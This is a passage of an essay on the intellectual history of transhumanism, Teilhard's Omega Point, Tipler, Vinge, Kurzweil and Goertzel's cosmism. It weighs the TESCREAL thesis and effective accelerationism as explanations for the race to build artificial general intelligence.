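- In 1939 the French engineer Jean Coutrot lectured on *transhumanisme* at Pontigny in Burgundy. Dard and Moatti (2016), in *Aux origines du mot transhumanisme*, find that he used it in three different senses. It could mean an alliance of different human types, a humanism that evolves over time, or the sum of all humanisms.
- In 1940 the Canadian writer W. D. Lighthall found a "transhumanism" in Saint Paul, by which he meant the human capacity to go beyond the human condition and meet God.
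- In 1949 Teilhard defined freedom as the chance for each person to "trans-humanise" himself.

Coutrot was a close friend of Huxley's brother, the novelist Aldous Huxley, so the word might have reached Huxley through him. Dard and Moatti think nobody will ever settle the question. Coutrot may in turn have got the word from Teilhard. In 1938 he heard a public reading of Teilhard's essay *L'Énergie humaine*, which he said had marked him deeply, and Dunér cites that essay, written in 1937, for one of Teilhard's earliest uses of "trans-human". For Huxley, though, the only documented source is Eliot. The word sounds secular but has a religious origin. In Eliot's play it describes a spiritual journey from suffering to an experience of the divine, and it goes back to a verb that Dante invented for his ascent into heaven.

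The modern movement took less from Huxley than the shared name suggests. In 1991 More printed a list of futuristic terms in the magazine *Extropy*. It credited "transhuman" to Huxley, who had not coined it, and "transhumanism" to More himself. A later version of the list dropped Huxley. More has since said that people in the movement learned of Huxley's usage only years after they had coined the term independently. The 1991 list casts some doubt on that account, but a name in a glossary doesn't show that anybody had studied Huxley's philosophy.

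Dunér thinks the continuity goes deeper. She points out that Huxley described life as "anti-entropic" in the 1960s, while More later made "extropy", the opposite of entropy, his central idea. Both also wanted humanity to take charge of its own evolution. Shared influences explain many of these likenesses, since both men had read Nietzsche and accepted Darwin. Dunér grants that More may simply have invented transhumanism again.

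Her study mostly leaves out artificial intelligence. The link to it is again *Extropy*, a small magazine whose 1991 list also included "singularity", so its readers met Vinge's term alongside Huxley's "transhumanism".

### Tipler's infinite computer

Tipler borrowed ideas from Teilhard as well as a name. In *The Anthropic Cosmological Principle* (1986), he and the cosmologist John Barrow discussed at length how well the laws of physics suit living things, and gave several pages to Teilhard. They also proposed a "Final Anthropic Principle", which holds that intelligent information processing must arise in the universe and will then never die out. The science writer Martin Gardner dismissed this principle as ridiculous.

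Tipler worked out the consequences in *The Physics of Immortality* (1994). He assumed that gravity would one day stop the expansion of the universe and pull everything back together in a "Big Crunch". That seems to leave only a finite time for thinking. But if a computer performs one step in the first half of the time remaining, another in half of what is then left, and so on, it never runs out of steps. More generally, suppose its speed is proportional to 1/(time left). If it starts when a time *T* remains, the number of steps it has completed when only a time *ε* remains is proportional to

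ln(*T*/*ε*)

This number grows without limit as *ε* shrinks to zero. The minds inside the computer would experience an endless life, although a clock outside would show that it had stopped.

Such a computer needs energy. Erasing one bit of information takes at least an amount of energy proportional to the temperature, and in a collapsing universe the temperature rises without limit. Tipler's solution was to have the universe collapse faster in some directions than in others. Some parts of the sky would then be hotter than others, and life could run engines on the difference. He calculated that this power would grow fast enough to meet the rising need. Life would also have to steer the collapse so that signals could keep crossing the whole universe. If signals could do so, the history of the universe would end in what is mathematically a single point, which Tipler named the Omega Point.

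Tipler then argued that the computer could resurrect the dead. Fedorov had no way to recover information about people who had left no trace, but Tipler thought this information was unnecessary. A human being is a finite physical system and can be in only a finite number of states, which he put at no more than 10 to the power of 10⁴⁵. A computer with unlimited capacity could therefore simulate every possible human being, including everyone who ever lived.

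The computer Tipler imagines would recreate the dead, but also every possible person who never lived. For each real grandmother, it would produce vast numbers of others with slightly different memories, and nothing in the simulation would show which was the right one. Tipler also has to assume that an exact copy of a person is that person, which many philosophers deny. And he has to assume that the final minds would be kind enough to give the dead a pleasant life, since the same computer could simulate every possible torture.

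Evidence against the physics came sooner, in 1998, when two teams of astronomers reported that exploding stars in distant galaxies were fainter than expected. The stars had to be farther away than a slowing expansion would have carried them, so the universe's expansion must have been speeding up. If the acceleration continues, there will be no Big Crunch. Distant galaxies will move permanently out of reach, and signals will not be able to cross the universe even once. Bostrom (2005) says in *A History of Transhumanist Thought* that endless expansion falsifies Tipler's prediction.

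In 1979, Dyson published a rival plan for an expanding universe. As space cools, each thought needs less energy, so a mind that thinks ever more slowly and hibernates between thoughts could have infinitely many of them on a finite supply of energy. The accelerating expansion is a problem for this plan too, because it leaves a very faint background warmth that sets a minimum on the energy each thought needs.

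Since 2024, a galaxy survey using a telescope in Arizona has produced tentative evidence that the acceleration of the universe's expansion is weakening. That makes the distant future harder to predict, but a weaker acceleration does not imply that the universe will collapse. Tipler has responded to the evidence for acceleration by suggesting that future life will make the universe collapse by converting matter into energy, because life must survive for ever. He seems to have kept the weakest step in Teilhard's argument, the inference from the need for permanence to Omega.

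Ćirković, who works on the far future of the universe and takes the subject seriously, calls Teilhard a "strong inspiration" for Tipler. He finds Tipler's religious interpretation occasionally appropriate but "mostly just funny or absurd". Bostrom says the ideas have not caught on among scientists or transhumanists. But they did reach Vinge.

### Vinge's last sentence

Vinge read his essay to a NASA conference in March 1993. Most of it is about computers, but several of its references are to older speculation about cosmic minds. He cited *Star Maker* when he remarked that science fiction writers could once place superhuman beings millions of years in the future and now had to expect them soon. He cited Dyson along with Barrow and Tipler for the idea that a mind might live as long as the universe. In his last sentence, he agreed with Dyson that God is "what mind becomes when it has passed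 beyond the scale of our comprehension".

The line comes from *Infinite in All Directions*, which began as Dyson's Gifford Lectures, a Scottish series on natural theology. Dyson went to church but had little interest in doctrine, and he made no clear distinction between mind and God. The philosopher Charles Hartshorne told him that his view resembled an old Christian heresy, Socinianism, in which God does not know everything and learns as the universe unfolds. Dyson was pleased, but he had already formed his view by then, so Socinianism is a predecessor of it and probably not its source.

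A chain of citations leads from Bernal and Stapledon through Dyson to Vinge's essay, the most influential early essay on the singularity. But Vinge's main idea did not come from them. He had already described the singularity in *Omni* magazine in 1983, five years before Dyson's book came out, comparing the arrival of greater intelligences to the centre of a black hole, which nobody can see into. He took the idea of an intelligence explosion from Good. Dyson's sentence seems to have appealed to him because it expressed his own point about incomprehensible minds so well.

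Vinge spent part of the essay on how badly things might go, including the physical extinction of the human race. He then turned to a gentler possibility in which people and machines merge, though he doubted that the old ideas of good and evil would apply. The closing quotation about God adds nothing to the argument, but it makes the prospect sound solemn and even attractive, and a reader who skipped it might come away more frightened.

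### The noosphere goes online

Vinge wrote before most people had used the World Wide Web. As it spread, writers borrowed Teilhard's ideas to explain it. The Canadian media theorist Marshall McLuhan, a Catholic convert, had made this easier by quoting Teilhard in *The Gutenberg Galaxy* (1962) and describing the noosphere as "a technological brain for the world". When *Wired* magazine started in 1993, it named McLuhan its patron saint.

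In June 1995 Wired published an article on Pierre Teilhard de Chardin by Jennifer Cobb Kreisberg, "A Globe, Clothing Itself with a Brain". She presented him as an obscure priest who had worked out the philosophy of the internet fifty years early. She quoted John Perry Barlow, a Grateful Dead lyricist and co-founder of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online. Barlow took Teilhard to mean that the purpose of all evolution so far had been to create a collective mind.

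A year earlier Kevin Kelly, *Wired*'s executive editor, had written in *Harper's Magazine* that nearly everybody on the Net sometimes glimpsed a vision of "wiring human and artificial minds into one planetary soul". French opens his study of Theosophy and transhumanism with this passage. Kelly doesn't name Teilhard or Blavatsky in that sentence, and he went on to call the Net "a bunch of highly engineered pieces of rock" joined by metal and glass. He does go a step beyond Teilhard by including artificial minds.

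Citing Teilhard made the internet, an unfamiliar technology, seem like the fulfilment of something, and it revived his hope that connecting people would unite them. His ideas were not needed to explain how the internet works, and citing him did not help anyone predict what it would do.

Some people who thought about superintelligence did have contact with this culture. In 2000 *Wired* published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", in which the computer scientist Bill Joy argued for giving up research on AI, nanotechnology and genetics that could threaten humanity. His alarm had started with a conversation with Kurzweil. But the magazine's article on Teilhard appeared two years after Vinge's essay, so it can't have been a source for Vinge, and Joy's fear of self-replicating machines doesn't draw on the idea of a planetary soul. The documents show that Teilhard's ideas reached *Wired*, but not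 that they passed from there into the theory of the singularity, only that some of the people who discussed the singularity also wrote for and read the magazine.

### Kurzweil's six epochs

In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil divided the history of the universe into six epochs. In the first four, information exists in the structure of atoms, then in DNA, then in the patterns of brains, and then in the designs of technology. In the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth, "the universe wakes up". Each epoch goes faster than the one before.

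Dunér notes that Huxley also divided evolution into phases. Huxley had three, the inorganic, the organic and the human, and Teilhard's matter, life and thought are much the same. The similarity is unsurprising, because almost anyone who tells the story of the universe from atoms to computers will include life and brains. Huxley's graph of 1917, with its sudden acceleration, is a closer match. But Huxley drew his curve without figures, while Kurzweil based his acceleration mainly on figures for computing power that he had collected himself. Kurzweil also plotted major events since the origin of life to show them coming faster and faster. This plot has the same weakness as Bucke's list of mystics, because people know more about recent times.

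Kurzweil's idea also resembles Huxley's self-conscious universe, but the two differ on how the universe becomes conscious. Huxley thought this was already happening because a few people understood the universe's history, whereas Kurzweil thinks it will happen when engineers have turned matter across the galaxies into something that computes.

Ray Kurzweil writes openly about the religious side of the singularity. He argued that evolution produces ever more knowledge, intelligence, beauty, creativity and love, and that believers describe God as having these qualities without limit. He concluded that evolution moves towards God but never arrives, and he called freeing thought from biology "an essentially spiritual undertaking". When Bill Gates asked him whether his new religion would have a God, he replied, "Not yet, but there will be." Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, by contrast, thought that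 Omega, the divine endpoint of evolution, already existed.

Kurzweil does not credit Teilhard when he introduces the epochs or in his history of the word "singularity". The influences he does mention include the Unitarian church his parents sent him to, where the children studied a different religion every six months and learned that there are "many paths to the truth", and the Tom Swift Jr. books he loved as a boy, whose hero always invents his way out of trouble. The church may help explain why he is so comfortable using the word "God", and the books may help explain why he expects every problem to have a technical solution. The only link between Kurzweil and Teilhard is still a resemblance between their ideas, which probably share Christian roots.

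### How a participant told the story

Bostrom's history is useful because he helped found the World Transhumanist Association in 1998 and knew many of the people involved. It begins with Gilgamesh's search for immortality and goes on to alchemists, Taoists, the Enlightenment and Darwin. It includes Haldane, Bernal, Stapledon and Clarke but omits Fedorov, even though other writers call him the first transhumanist.

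Bostrom discusses Teilhard only briefly, when he separates the singularity described by Good and Vinge from an "eschatological version" that he traces from Teilhard through Tipler. He thinks this version may please people "who fancy a marriage between mysticism and science", and he wants big questions settled by critical reason and the best available evidence.

Bostrom had a motive for distancing transhumanism from mystics. He writes that the World Transhumanist Association aimed to make transhumanism academically respectable and free it from the "cultishness" that critics saw in its earlier gatherings. He calls Huxley a distinguished biologist and quotes his phrase "this new belief", but Huxley's private note about a "religion of the future" was still in an archive in Texas. The original version of Bostrom's article also misdated the origin of the word "transhumanism" to 1927, while a later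 reprint quotes Huxley's 1957 essay.

Even so, his division of the subject fits the documents. The people who wrote about a final cosmic mind often cited one another, and some of them cited Teilhard. Good mentioned none of them when he predicted that a machine might improve itself. Vinge cited both Good and writers on cosmic mind, but he based his case for the singularity on hardware, networks and competition. Tipler is the only one of these writers whose argument used a premise from Teilhard, which he needed for his claim that life must last for ever.

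The table gives the highest grade of evidence for each route, from 1 (citation) to 4 (resemblance alone).

| Route | Best evidence | Grade | What it carried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernal and Stapledon to Clarke and Dyson | Clarke credited Stapledon; Dyson credited both | 1 | Imagery of group minds and life among the stars |
| Stapledon and Dyson to Vinge | Vinge cited *Star Maker* and quoted Dyson on God | 1 | Imagery, and a hopeful tone at the end |
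| Teilhard to Huxley | Friendship, letters and Huxley's own acknowledgement | 1 | Vocabulary, such as "noosphere" |
| Huxley to the Extropians | *Extropy* credited him with "transhuman" in 1991 | 1 for the word, 3 for the outlook | Vocabulary, and perhaps the value of directing evolution |
| Teilhard to Tipler | Tipler discussed him and took the name "Omega Point" | 1 | Vocabulary, and the premise that mind must last for ever |
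| Barrow and Tipler to Vinge | Vinge cited their book | 1 | A side point about very long lives |
| Teilhard to *Wired* | McLuhan quoted him; *Wired* ran an article on him | 1 | Vocabulary, and the hope that networks unite people |
| *Wired* to writers on superintelligence | Shared authors and readers | 2 | No identifiable idea |
| Teilhard and Huxley to Kurzweil | Similar stages and a universe that wakes up | 4, perhaps 3 | Shared imagery, with no proof of borrowing |

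## Did cosmism shape the effort to build general AI?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine that can do roughly the whole range of intellectual work that people can, instead of one task such as playing chess. Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* points out that the term has no agreed exact definition, but OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are all trying to build AGI. Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who helped give the field its name, calls his outlook cosmism, and two prominent critics of the industry count cosmism among the ideologies that drive it. Goertzel took ideas from religious and esoteric writers but very little from the Russian cosmists, and his cosmism seems to have had hardly any effect on the companies now leading AGI development.

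### Goertzel's manifesto

According to IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?*, Goertzel popularised the term "artificial general intelligence" in 2007 at the suggestion of Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. Legg had worked at Goertzel's software company around 2000. The physicist Mark Gubrud had already used the phrase in a 1997 paper on military technology, but it didn't catch on then.

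Three years after the term took hold, Goertzel (2010) described cosmism in *A Cosmist Manifesto* as a practical philosophy of exploring, understanding and enjoying the cosmos. He says its basic theme came to him between the ages of six and nine, when he was reading classic science fiction, Will Durant's history of civilisation and one of his mother's textbooks on the life of the Buddha. Both the novelists and the sages seemed to him to be pushing beyond "boring, annoying old everyday human reality".

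Two or three years later Goertzel read P. D. Ouspensky, a Russian esoteric writer who had belonged to the Theosophical Society before he became Gurdjieff's best-known pupil. Goertzel doesn't say which of Ouspensky's books he read, but *Tertium Organum* discusses Bucke's *Cosmic Consciousness* at length, so he could easily have met the idea that human awareness is evolving into something higher. He names an esoteric writer as part of his education, which is better evidence of esoteric influence than anyone has produced for Kurzweil.

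Tsiolkovsky would have welcomed two of the manifesto's principles. One is panpsychism, the view that everything that exists has some form of awareness, or at least "proto-awareness". The other is that the universe as a whole quite likely has a mind, which people can appreciate about as well as a bacterium inside a human body can appreciate human thought. Goertzel's *Some Cosmist Principles* (2010), a version he posted that January, presents the universal mind "as a result" of panpsychism. The book omits those words, which is an improvement. Panpsychism doesn't imply a universal mind, just as the consciousness of everyone in a football crowd doesn't make the crowd itself conscious.

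Neither principle has much to do with building AI. If a universal mind exists, nobody has to build it. Machine minds come up much further down the list, where Goertzel writes that current evidence suggests people will be able "to build 'gods'". For the evidence that minds will soon outgrow the human brain, he refers readers to Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* and to *The Spike*, by the writer Damien Broderick. Someone who rejected panpsychism would therefore have just as much reason to expect superintelligence.

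Goertzel says he chose the word "cosmism" "basically for lack of a better one". He thought "transhumanism" put too much emphasis on humanity, "Singularitarianism" committed him to one class of futures, and "futurism" was too broad. He thought earlier uses of "cosmism" were in much the same spirit as his own but wrote that he was "largely ignoring the particulars". His two-page history of the word mostly quotes Wikipedia. It dates the term to the Russian cosmists of the mid-1800s, more than a century before the label appeared. It gives Tsiolkovsky a few lines on space colonies, living atoms and radiant humanity, and doesn't mention Fedorov. Goertzel apparently worked out his views first and looked up the Russians afterwards.

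### De Garis and Prisco

The same short history includes Goertzel's friend Hugo de Garis, an Australian researcher who tried to build artificial brains from circuits that evolved. In *The Artilect War* (2005), de Garis predicted that humanity would split over whether to make godlike machines, with "Cosmists" in favor and "Terrans" opposed. He thought their dispute could lead to a war that killed billions. His Cosmists would take that risk because they consider the fate of one species on one planet trivial compared with what such machines might do in the universe, whereas Fedorov wanted nobody left behind.

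The manifesto opens with ten "Cosmist Convictions", which Goertzel edited from a list by Giulio Prisco, an Italian physicist and writer. They predict that people will merge with technology, build sentient AI, copy their own minds into computers, spread to the stars and steer the evolution of the cosmos. They also predict that science will deliver most of what religions have promised, and will eventually resurrect the dead by "copying them to the future". Prisco added that he meant "will" in "the sense of intention", not inevitability. Teilhard, by contrast, thought the planet was converging regardless of what people wanted.

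Prisco cares more about the Russian past than Goertzel does. Prisco (2015), in *Viewpoints on Modern Cosmism*, puts technological resurrection at the centre of both Russian and modern cosmism and traces it to Fedorov. He also repeats the story that Fedorov's ideas inspired the Soviet space programme, though Siddiqi found no evidence for it. Prisco's citation is good evidence that the hope of raising the dead passed from Fedorov to modern cosmism, but Prisco was a writer on technology and religion and was not running an AI laboratory.

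### Turchin's metasystems

Goertzel dedicated his book to Valentin Turchin (1931–2010), a Soviet physicist and computer scientist with whom he had worked in New Jersey on a technique for making programs run faster. Goertzel writes that he never explicitly discussed cosmism with Turchin but had rarely met anyone "more Cosmist in their attitudes".

Turchin wrote his main philosophical book, *The Phenomenon of Science* (Turchin, 1977), in the 1960s. A Soviet publisher accepted it but dropped it when he got into trouble for defending dissidents, and it was published in New York instead. The book describes the history of life, up to and including modern physics, as a series of "metasystem transitions", in which a new system takes control of a set of existing systems and organises them. Something that used to be fixed can then vary, which allows trial and error.

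His account of thinking is a good example. A dog knows that someone can move a bench, and it knows that it can jump a fence from a bench that stands next to it. But unless a trainer teaches it to, it won't drag the bench to the fence, because it can only associate things that have already come together in its experience. People can put together things that never have. Turchin sets this out as a table of which situations lead to which others:

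- A leads to B, C or D.
- D leads to G, H, I or J.
- I leads to B, C or Z.

No line in the table leads directly from A to Z, so an animal that wants Z gets stuck or acts at random. A human connects the lines in imagination, finds the route from A through D and I to Z, and adds it to the table. Turchin's formula for this is "control of associating = thinking".

Turchin credited apes with the beginnings of the ability and other animals with very little of it. Later experiments suggest that he underestimated animals. New Caledonian crows, for instance, will use a short stick to fetch a longer one that can reach the food. The transition may have been much more gradual than Turchin thought.

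The next transition in his scheme brings thinking under control, through language and culture, and turns society into a "single super-being" with science as its brain. Turchin expected engineers to connect people's nervous systems directly someday, and he thought it likely that their minds would then merge into "a single Supreme Soul", which need never die. He thought resurrecting people who had already died was neither possible nor necessary, and wrote, "Like the apes from which they originated, people are not worth resurrection."

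Some of this comes from Teilhard. Turchin credits Le Roy and Teilhard with the word "noosphere", says that Vernadsky took up their ideas, and quotes a passage from *The Phenomenon of Man* in which humanity is "the axis and leading shoot of evolution". In his last chapter, Turchin gives science the same position, as "the leading shoot in the evolution of the universe". The historian Loren Graham, who wrote the foreword to Turchin's book, thought its title probably echoed Teilhard's deliberately, though he called Turchin's debts to earlier writers "fragmentary and selective". Turchin doesn't mention Fedorov or Tsiolkovsky in the chapters on human society and the future. He does mention Vernadsky, but in the 1960s nobody had yet called Vernadsky a cosmist in print.

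Graham also says that Turchin saw no goals in evolution, only random variation and selection. That is true of the mechanism, but Turchin also writes about "a majestic general plan" of growing complexity, and he warns that ethical teachings which go against it will "be erased from the memory of the world". He still asks why anyone should care about the plan of evolution, and answers that no scientific finding can force anybody to, so a person has to choose.

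Turchin had good reason to worry about super-beings. His institute dismissed him in 1974, and he later chaired the Moscow chapter of Amnesty International. He admitted that a crude version of his theory could justify a totalitarian state, but argued that a good union would leave people free, as cells in a body go on feeding and dividing. The comparison is a poor one, because bodies kill cells that divide when they shouldn't, and most nerve cells never divide again.

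Turchin gave machines a modest role. He expected them to take over routine research and eventually set up experiments on their own, while people moved on to whatever work was still creative. By his definition, nothing a computer does within an existing system of control is creative. His theory includes a collective human mind, but no machine that surpasses people.

### The global brain

Turchin emigrated to the United States in 1977. Around 1990 he and two younger systems theorists, Cliff Joslyn and the Belgian Francis Heylighen, began the Principia Cybernetica Project, an attempt to write a complete evolutionary philosophy together over computer networks. Heylighen later helped scan Turchin's book for the project's website.

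Heylighen thought the World Wide Web could become the nervous system of the super-being. In the mid-1990s he and Johan Bollen tested a web that learned from its users. They made a page for each of 150 common English nouns and let visitors click from word to word. Whenever someone followed a link, the software strengthened it. If people often went from A to B and then from B to C, the software began to offer a direct link from A to C. Words with related meanings gradually became connected.

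This is like Turchin's table, except that no one had to imagine the shortcut. The result is clever, and search engines and shopping sites now learn from people's clicks in similar ways. But in the experiment, only the visitors understood anything. Heylighen called the goal a "global brain", and in his history of the idea he included Teilhard among its forerunners.

There is a documented path from Teilhard to Goertzel, a leading AGI researcher. Turchin quoted Teilhard, and Goertzel knew Turchin, dedicated a book to him and called him one of the visionaries behind the global brain. The influence of the global brain idea is easiest to see in SingularityNET, which Goertzel founded in 2017 as an open market where AI programs can buy services from one another. The laboratories that attracted most of the money instead trained very large neural networks on huge amounts of text, on computers that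 a single company controlled. Nothing in that method comes from Turchin or the global brain.

### The TESCREAL thesis

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies bias in algorithms, and the philosopher Émile Torres believe that such ideas are much more closely connected to the AI industry. Their acronym TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect the singularity and want to help bring it about. Rationalism here means an online community, founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose members try to reason better. Effective altruists use evidence to decide how their money and time can do the most good, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live thousands or millions of years from now.

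The acronym began as a way to save space. In Truthdig's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*, the transcript of a 2023 public discussion, Torres explains that they repeatedly had to list a single person's affiliations in their draft paper. Bostrom, for example, was a transhumanist who had taken part in the Extropian movement, was close to the rationalists and effective altruists, and helped to found longtermism. Torres had also been a longtermist and knew many of these people's writings well.

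The finished paper came out in 2024. Jaiswal (2025) summarises its argument in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. Transhumanism grew out of the eugenics of Francis Galton and his followers, who tried to improve the human stock by controlling who had children. The other six movements are closely tied to transhumanism, and all seven share members, a tendency to rank people by intelligence, and a belief that the future holds either paradise or doom. Rich supporters, including Elon Musk, Peter Thiel, Sam Altman and the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle, and much of the funding for AGI results from this. The paper draws on the movements' own writings, journalists' investigations of the funding, and histories of eugenics.

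Gebru and Torres also make a practical objection that doesn't depend on this history. Engineers can test a bridge or a medical scanner because it has a definite job, but nobody can draw up a complete set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. That seems right, though testers can still look for particular dangers.

The authors concede that many people who work on AGI don't hold these views and may not know how close they are to them. Their claim is about what drives the race, as Globaia also stresses. Torres puts it more strongly in the encyclopedia entry *TESCREAL*, adding "19th-century Russian Cosmism" to the movement's roots and concluding that the race "emerged to fulfill the cosmic mission of realizing utopia".

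Neither Gebru nor Torres started from the Russian cosmists. In the Truthdig discussion, Gebru says she didn't know what cosmism was until she read Goertzel's 2007 book on AGI for the paper, and then his manifesto. In the manifesto she saw a direct link between cosmism and AGI: in her reading, Goertzel wants AGI because he wants minds that are no longer human. Torres calls cosmism "transhumanism on steroids", mentions its long Russian history, and says that they are really concerned with Goertzel's version.

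Gebru is mostly right about Goertzel. In his manifesto, he welcomes minds "far beyond the human domain", and he clearly sees AGI as part of something larger than engineering. But he also wrote a milder definition of cosmism with R. U. Sirius and Jay Cornell, which Prisco quotes. It describes cosmism as "a sort of philosophically laid-back version of transhumanism" that doesn't require anyone to commit to AGI. Cosmism in this sense seems unlikely to have started a race to build AGI.

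The evidence that nineteenth-century cosmism shaped the effort to build general AI is weak. Prisco's use of Fedorov supports such an influence, but Goertzel's account of how he chose the word "cosmism" counts against it. Tsiolkovsky wanted whole peoples to die out, which would make him relevant to a history of eugenics. But Goertzel's summary of him doesn't mention this, and there is no sign that anyone at an AI company got the idea from him.

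The descent from eugenics through Huxley has a similar gap, since the Extropians may never have studied him. Torres's argument is stronger when it draws on the opinions of living people, such as the longtermists who have cited Charles Murray with approval. Murray is best known for *The Bell Curve* (1994), which suggested that genes probably explain part of the difference in average IQ between black and white Americans. Those citations are evidence about the people who made them, and they are equally troubling whether or not those people's ideas descend from eugenics.

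Some writers link the Russians to Silicon Valley only by pointing out similarities. In *The Enchanted Biopolitics of Dark Cosmism*, Genovese compares the Bolshevik Aleksandr Bogdanov, who wanted comrades to exchange blood so that young and old would both benefit, with an American company that sold young people's blood plasma to older customers for thousands of dollars. Genovese says the company inverted Bogdanov's vision. The comparison contrasts socialism and capitalism very well, but it doesn't show that the company's founder had heard of Bogdanov. Experiments on mice that share a blood supply are a more likely source of the company's idea.

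### The critics of the acronym

One of the first long replies, *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*, came out in June 2023, before the paper did. In it, the sociologist James Hughes and the researcher Eli Sennesh argued that the thesis had the form of a conspiracy theory because it treated philosophies that contradict one another as a single movement with a hidden purpose. They also objected that it omitted the left's part in this history. Socialists such as Bernal wanted to remake the human body long before Silicon Valley existed, and Hughes himself has argued for a social-democratic transhumanism for decades.

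Hughes is hardly neutral, since he ran the World Transhumanist Association and spoke at a conference on modern cosmism in 2015. But his objection about contradictions is sound. In 2010, the year of his manifesto, Goertzel published an essay against what he called the "scary idea" of the Singularity Institute, where he had been director of research. The idea was that an advanced AI would almost certainly destroy humanity unless its designers could prove it safe. A cosmist and the founders of rationalism disagreed about the most important practical question in the field, whether to go ahead with building advanced AI.

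In the Truthdig discussion, Torres divides the bundle's adherents into accelerationists, who think AGI probably won't kill everyone, and "doomers" such as Yudkowsky, who think it probably will. Torres says both groups want the same future of digital minds spread across space, which is broadly true of the leading figures. But this hope leads some people to build AGI quickly and others to demand a halt, so some other factor must explain why the builders won.

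In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative at all. Many of the shocking examples in Torres's articles are thought experiments, such as Yudkowsky's question of whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for an unimaginably large number of people to each get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan objects that moral philosophers have always used such cases in their arguments. Someone who judges the dust specks worse does not necessarily want to colonise the galaxy.

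Of the movements that Gebru and Torres group together, cosmism is the one whose inclusion has had the fewest defenders. Some effective altruists who discussed the thesis online accepted that the movements overlap, because their members attend the same parties and take money from the same donors, but thought that including cosmism was a stretch. Oliver Habryka, who runs the rationalist forum LessWrong, said he had never met a cosmist. Modern cosmism has a manifesto and a small circle of admirers, whereas transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism all have organisations and thousands of members. Gebru and Torres's argument about the industry would be almost as strong without cosmism.

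### Effective accelerationism and the will of the universe

Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a newer movement that began online in 2022, sounds much more like the old cosmists. Its founding text, *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, states that the movement aims to follow the "will of the universe" and "has no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence. Two writers wrote it as Beff Jezos and bayeslord. Jezos turned out to be Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google. The movement's name parodies effective altruism.

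*The Will of the Universe* is also the title of Tsiolkovsky's 1928 booklet. The match is striking but could easily be a coincidence, since anyone who thinks the universe is heading somewhere may say that it has a will. Verdon and bayeslord get their direction from thermodynamics, particularly the physicist Jeremy England's work on how matter behaves when energy flows through it. Changes that absorb energy and release it as heat are hard to undo, so under the right conditions matter can drift into arrangements that are good at using up energy. Living things are very good at this. The e/acc founders infer that the universe favours ever larger and smarter civilisations, which find and use more energy.

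England's results don't support the accelerationists' argument. They concern particular kinds of systems under particular conditions, and they don't single out intelligence. Even the lifeless Moon turns nearly nine-tenths of the sunlight that falls on it into heat, so the process doesn't require a civilisation. And even if physics did make intelligent energy users more likely, it wouldn't follow that anybody should help bring them about. Turchin saw this problem in the 1960s and said that people had to choose their goals for themselves. Accelerationists also have trouble explaining why a tendency built into physics would need people to promote it on social media.

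E/acc did win support from investors. Marc Andreessen, a billionaire technology investor, named both founders among the "patron saints" of his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023. Torres (2023) reports in *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares* that Andreessen had described himself as a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile earlier that year. He was probably trying to annoy people who used the word as an insult. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, quotes Torres's view that the accelerationists and the effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future.

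In *TESCREALism. Has The Silicon Valley Ruling Class Gone To Crazy Town?*, Sirius reports Torres's view that these ideas are dangerous mainly because they influence the very rich. An investor who believes that the universe wants more computing may well lobby against rules that would slow it down. But an investor with shares in AI companies has a financial motive to do so anyway. E/acc is also too recent to explain how the race began, since DeepMind was founded in 2010, OpenAI in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021.

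### What else could have started the race?

Researchers wanted machines with general intelligence long before any of the seven movements existed in their present form. The 1955 proposal for the Dartmouth workshop, where the field of AI got its name, aimed at machines that could simulate every feature of intelligence. Progress was slow, and most researchers turned to narrower problems. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where's the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell says that "AGI" became popular around 2000, after successes such as the chess computer Deep Blue, among colleagues frustrated by this shift. They used the term "to try to get back to that original goal". On her account, Goertzel's word spread because it was useful within computer science, and most people who used it did not need his philosophy.

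Profit is the obvious explanation for the size of the race to build general AI. OpenAI's charter, which Globaia quotes, defines AGI in economic terms, as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google bought DeepMind in 2014, Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and about $10 billion more in 2023, and Amazon invested heavily in Anthropic. These companies sell computing and software, and they would have wanted machines that do office work regardless of anyone's beliefs about the cosmos.

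But profit doesn't explain the early years well. In 2010 DeepMind had no product, and most investors and academics thought that working on general AI was hopeless. Its founders met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference run by the Singularity Institute, and he became one of their first backers. Tallinn also invested. OpenAI started as a non-profit. Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky had got many of its people interested in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthropic raised hundreds of millions of dollars from Tallinn and from Sam Bankman-Fried, an effective altruist later convicted of fraud.

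The founding of the leading AI laboratories is the best evidence for the TESCREAL thesis, and it is strong evidence. People who believed in superintelligence, or feared it, founded and paid for these laboratories when few others would. Fear motivated them nearly as much as hope. Musk, for example, helped start OpenAI partly because he didn't trust Google with the technology. But the beliefs that motivated them came from Good, Vinge, Yudkowsky and Bostrom. Those beliefs were about machines that improve themselves, and owed little to ideas about a universal mind or the resurrection of the dead. Goertzel was close to these events because he knew Legg and worked for the Singularity Institute. Even in his circle, people were motivated by singularitarian ideas, which he shared with many who had never called themselves cosmists.

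Gebru's recollections fit this order of events. More than ten years before the 2023 discussion, an acquaintance told her that Thiel had urged an effective altruist conference to work on AI to save the world. She found the idea ridiculous, and says many people in the field used to laugh at such talk. By 2023 she couldn't avoid it, because people with those views were at the forefront of the funding. In the meantime, neural networks had begun to work extremely well, which made those people look less foolish and attracted many investors with no particular commitment to their ideas.

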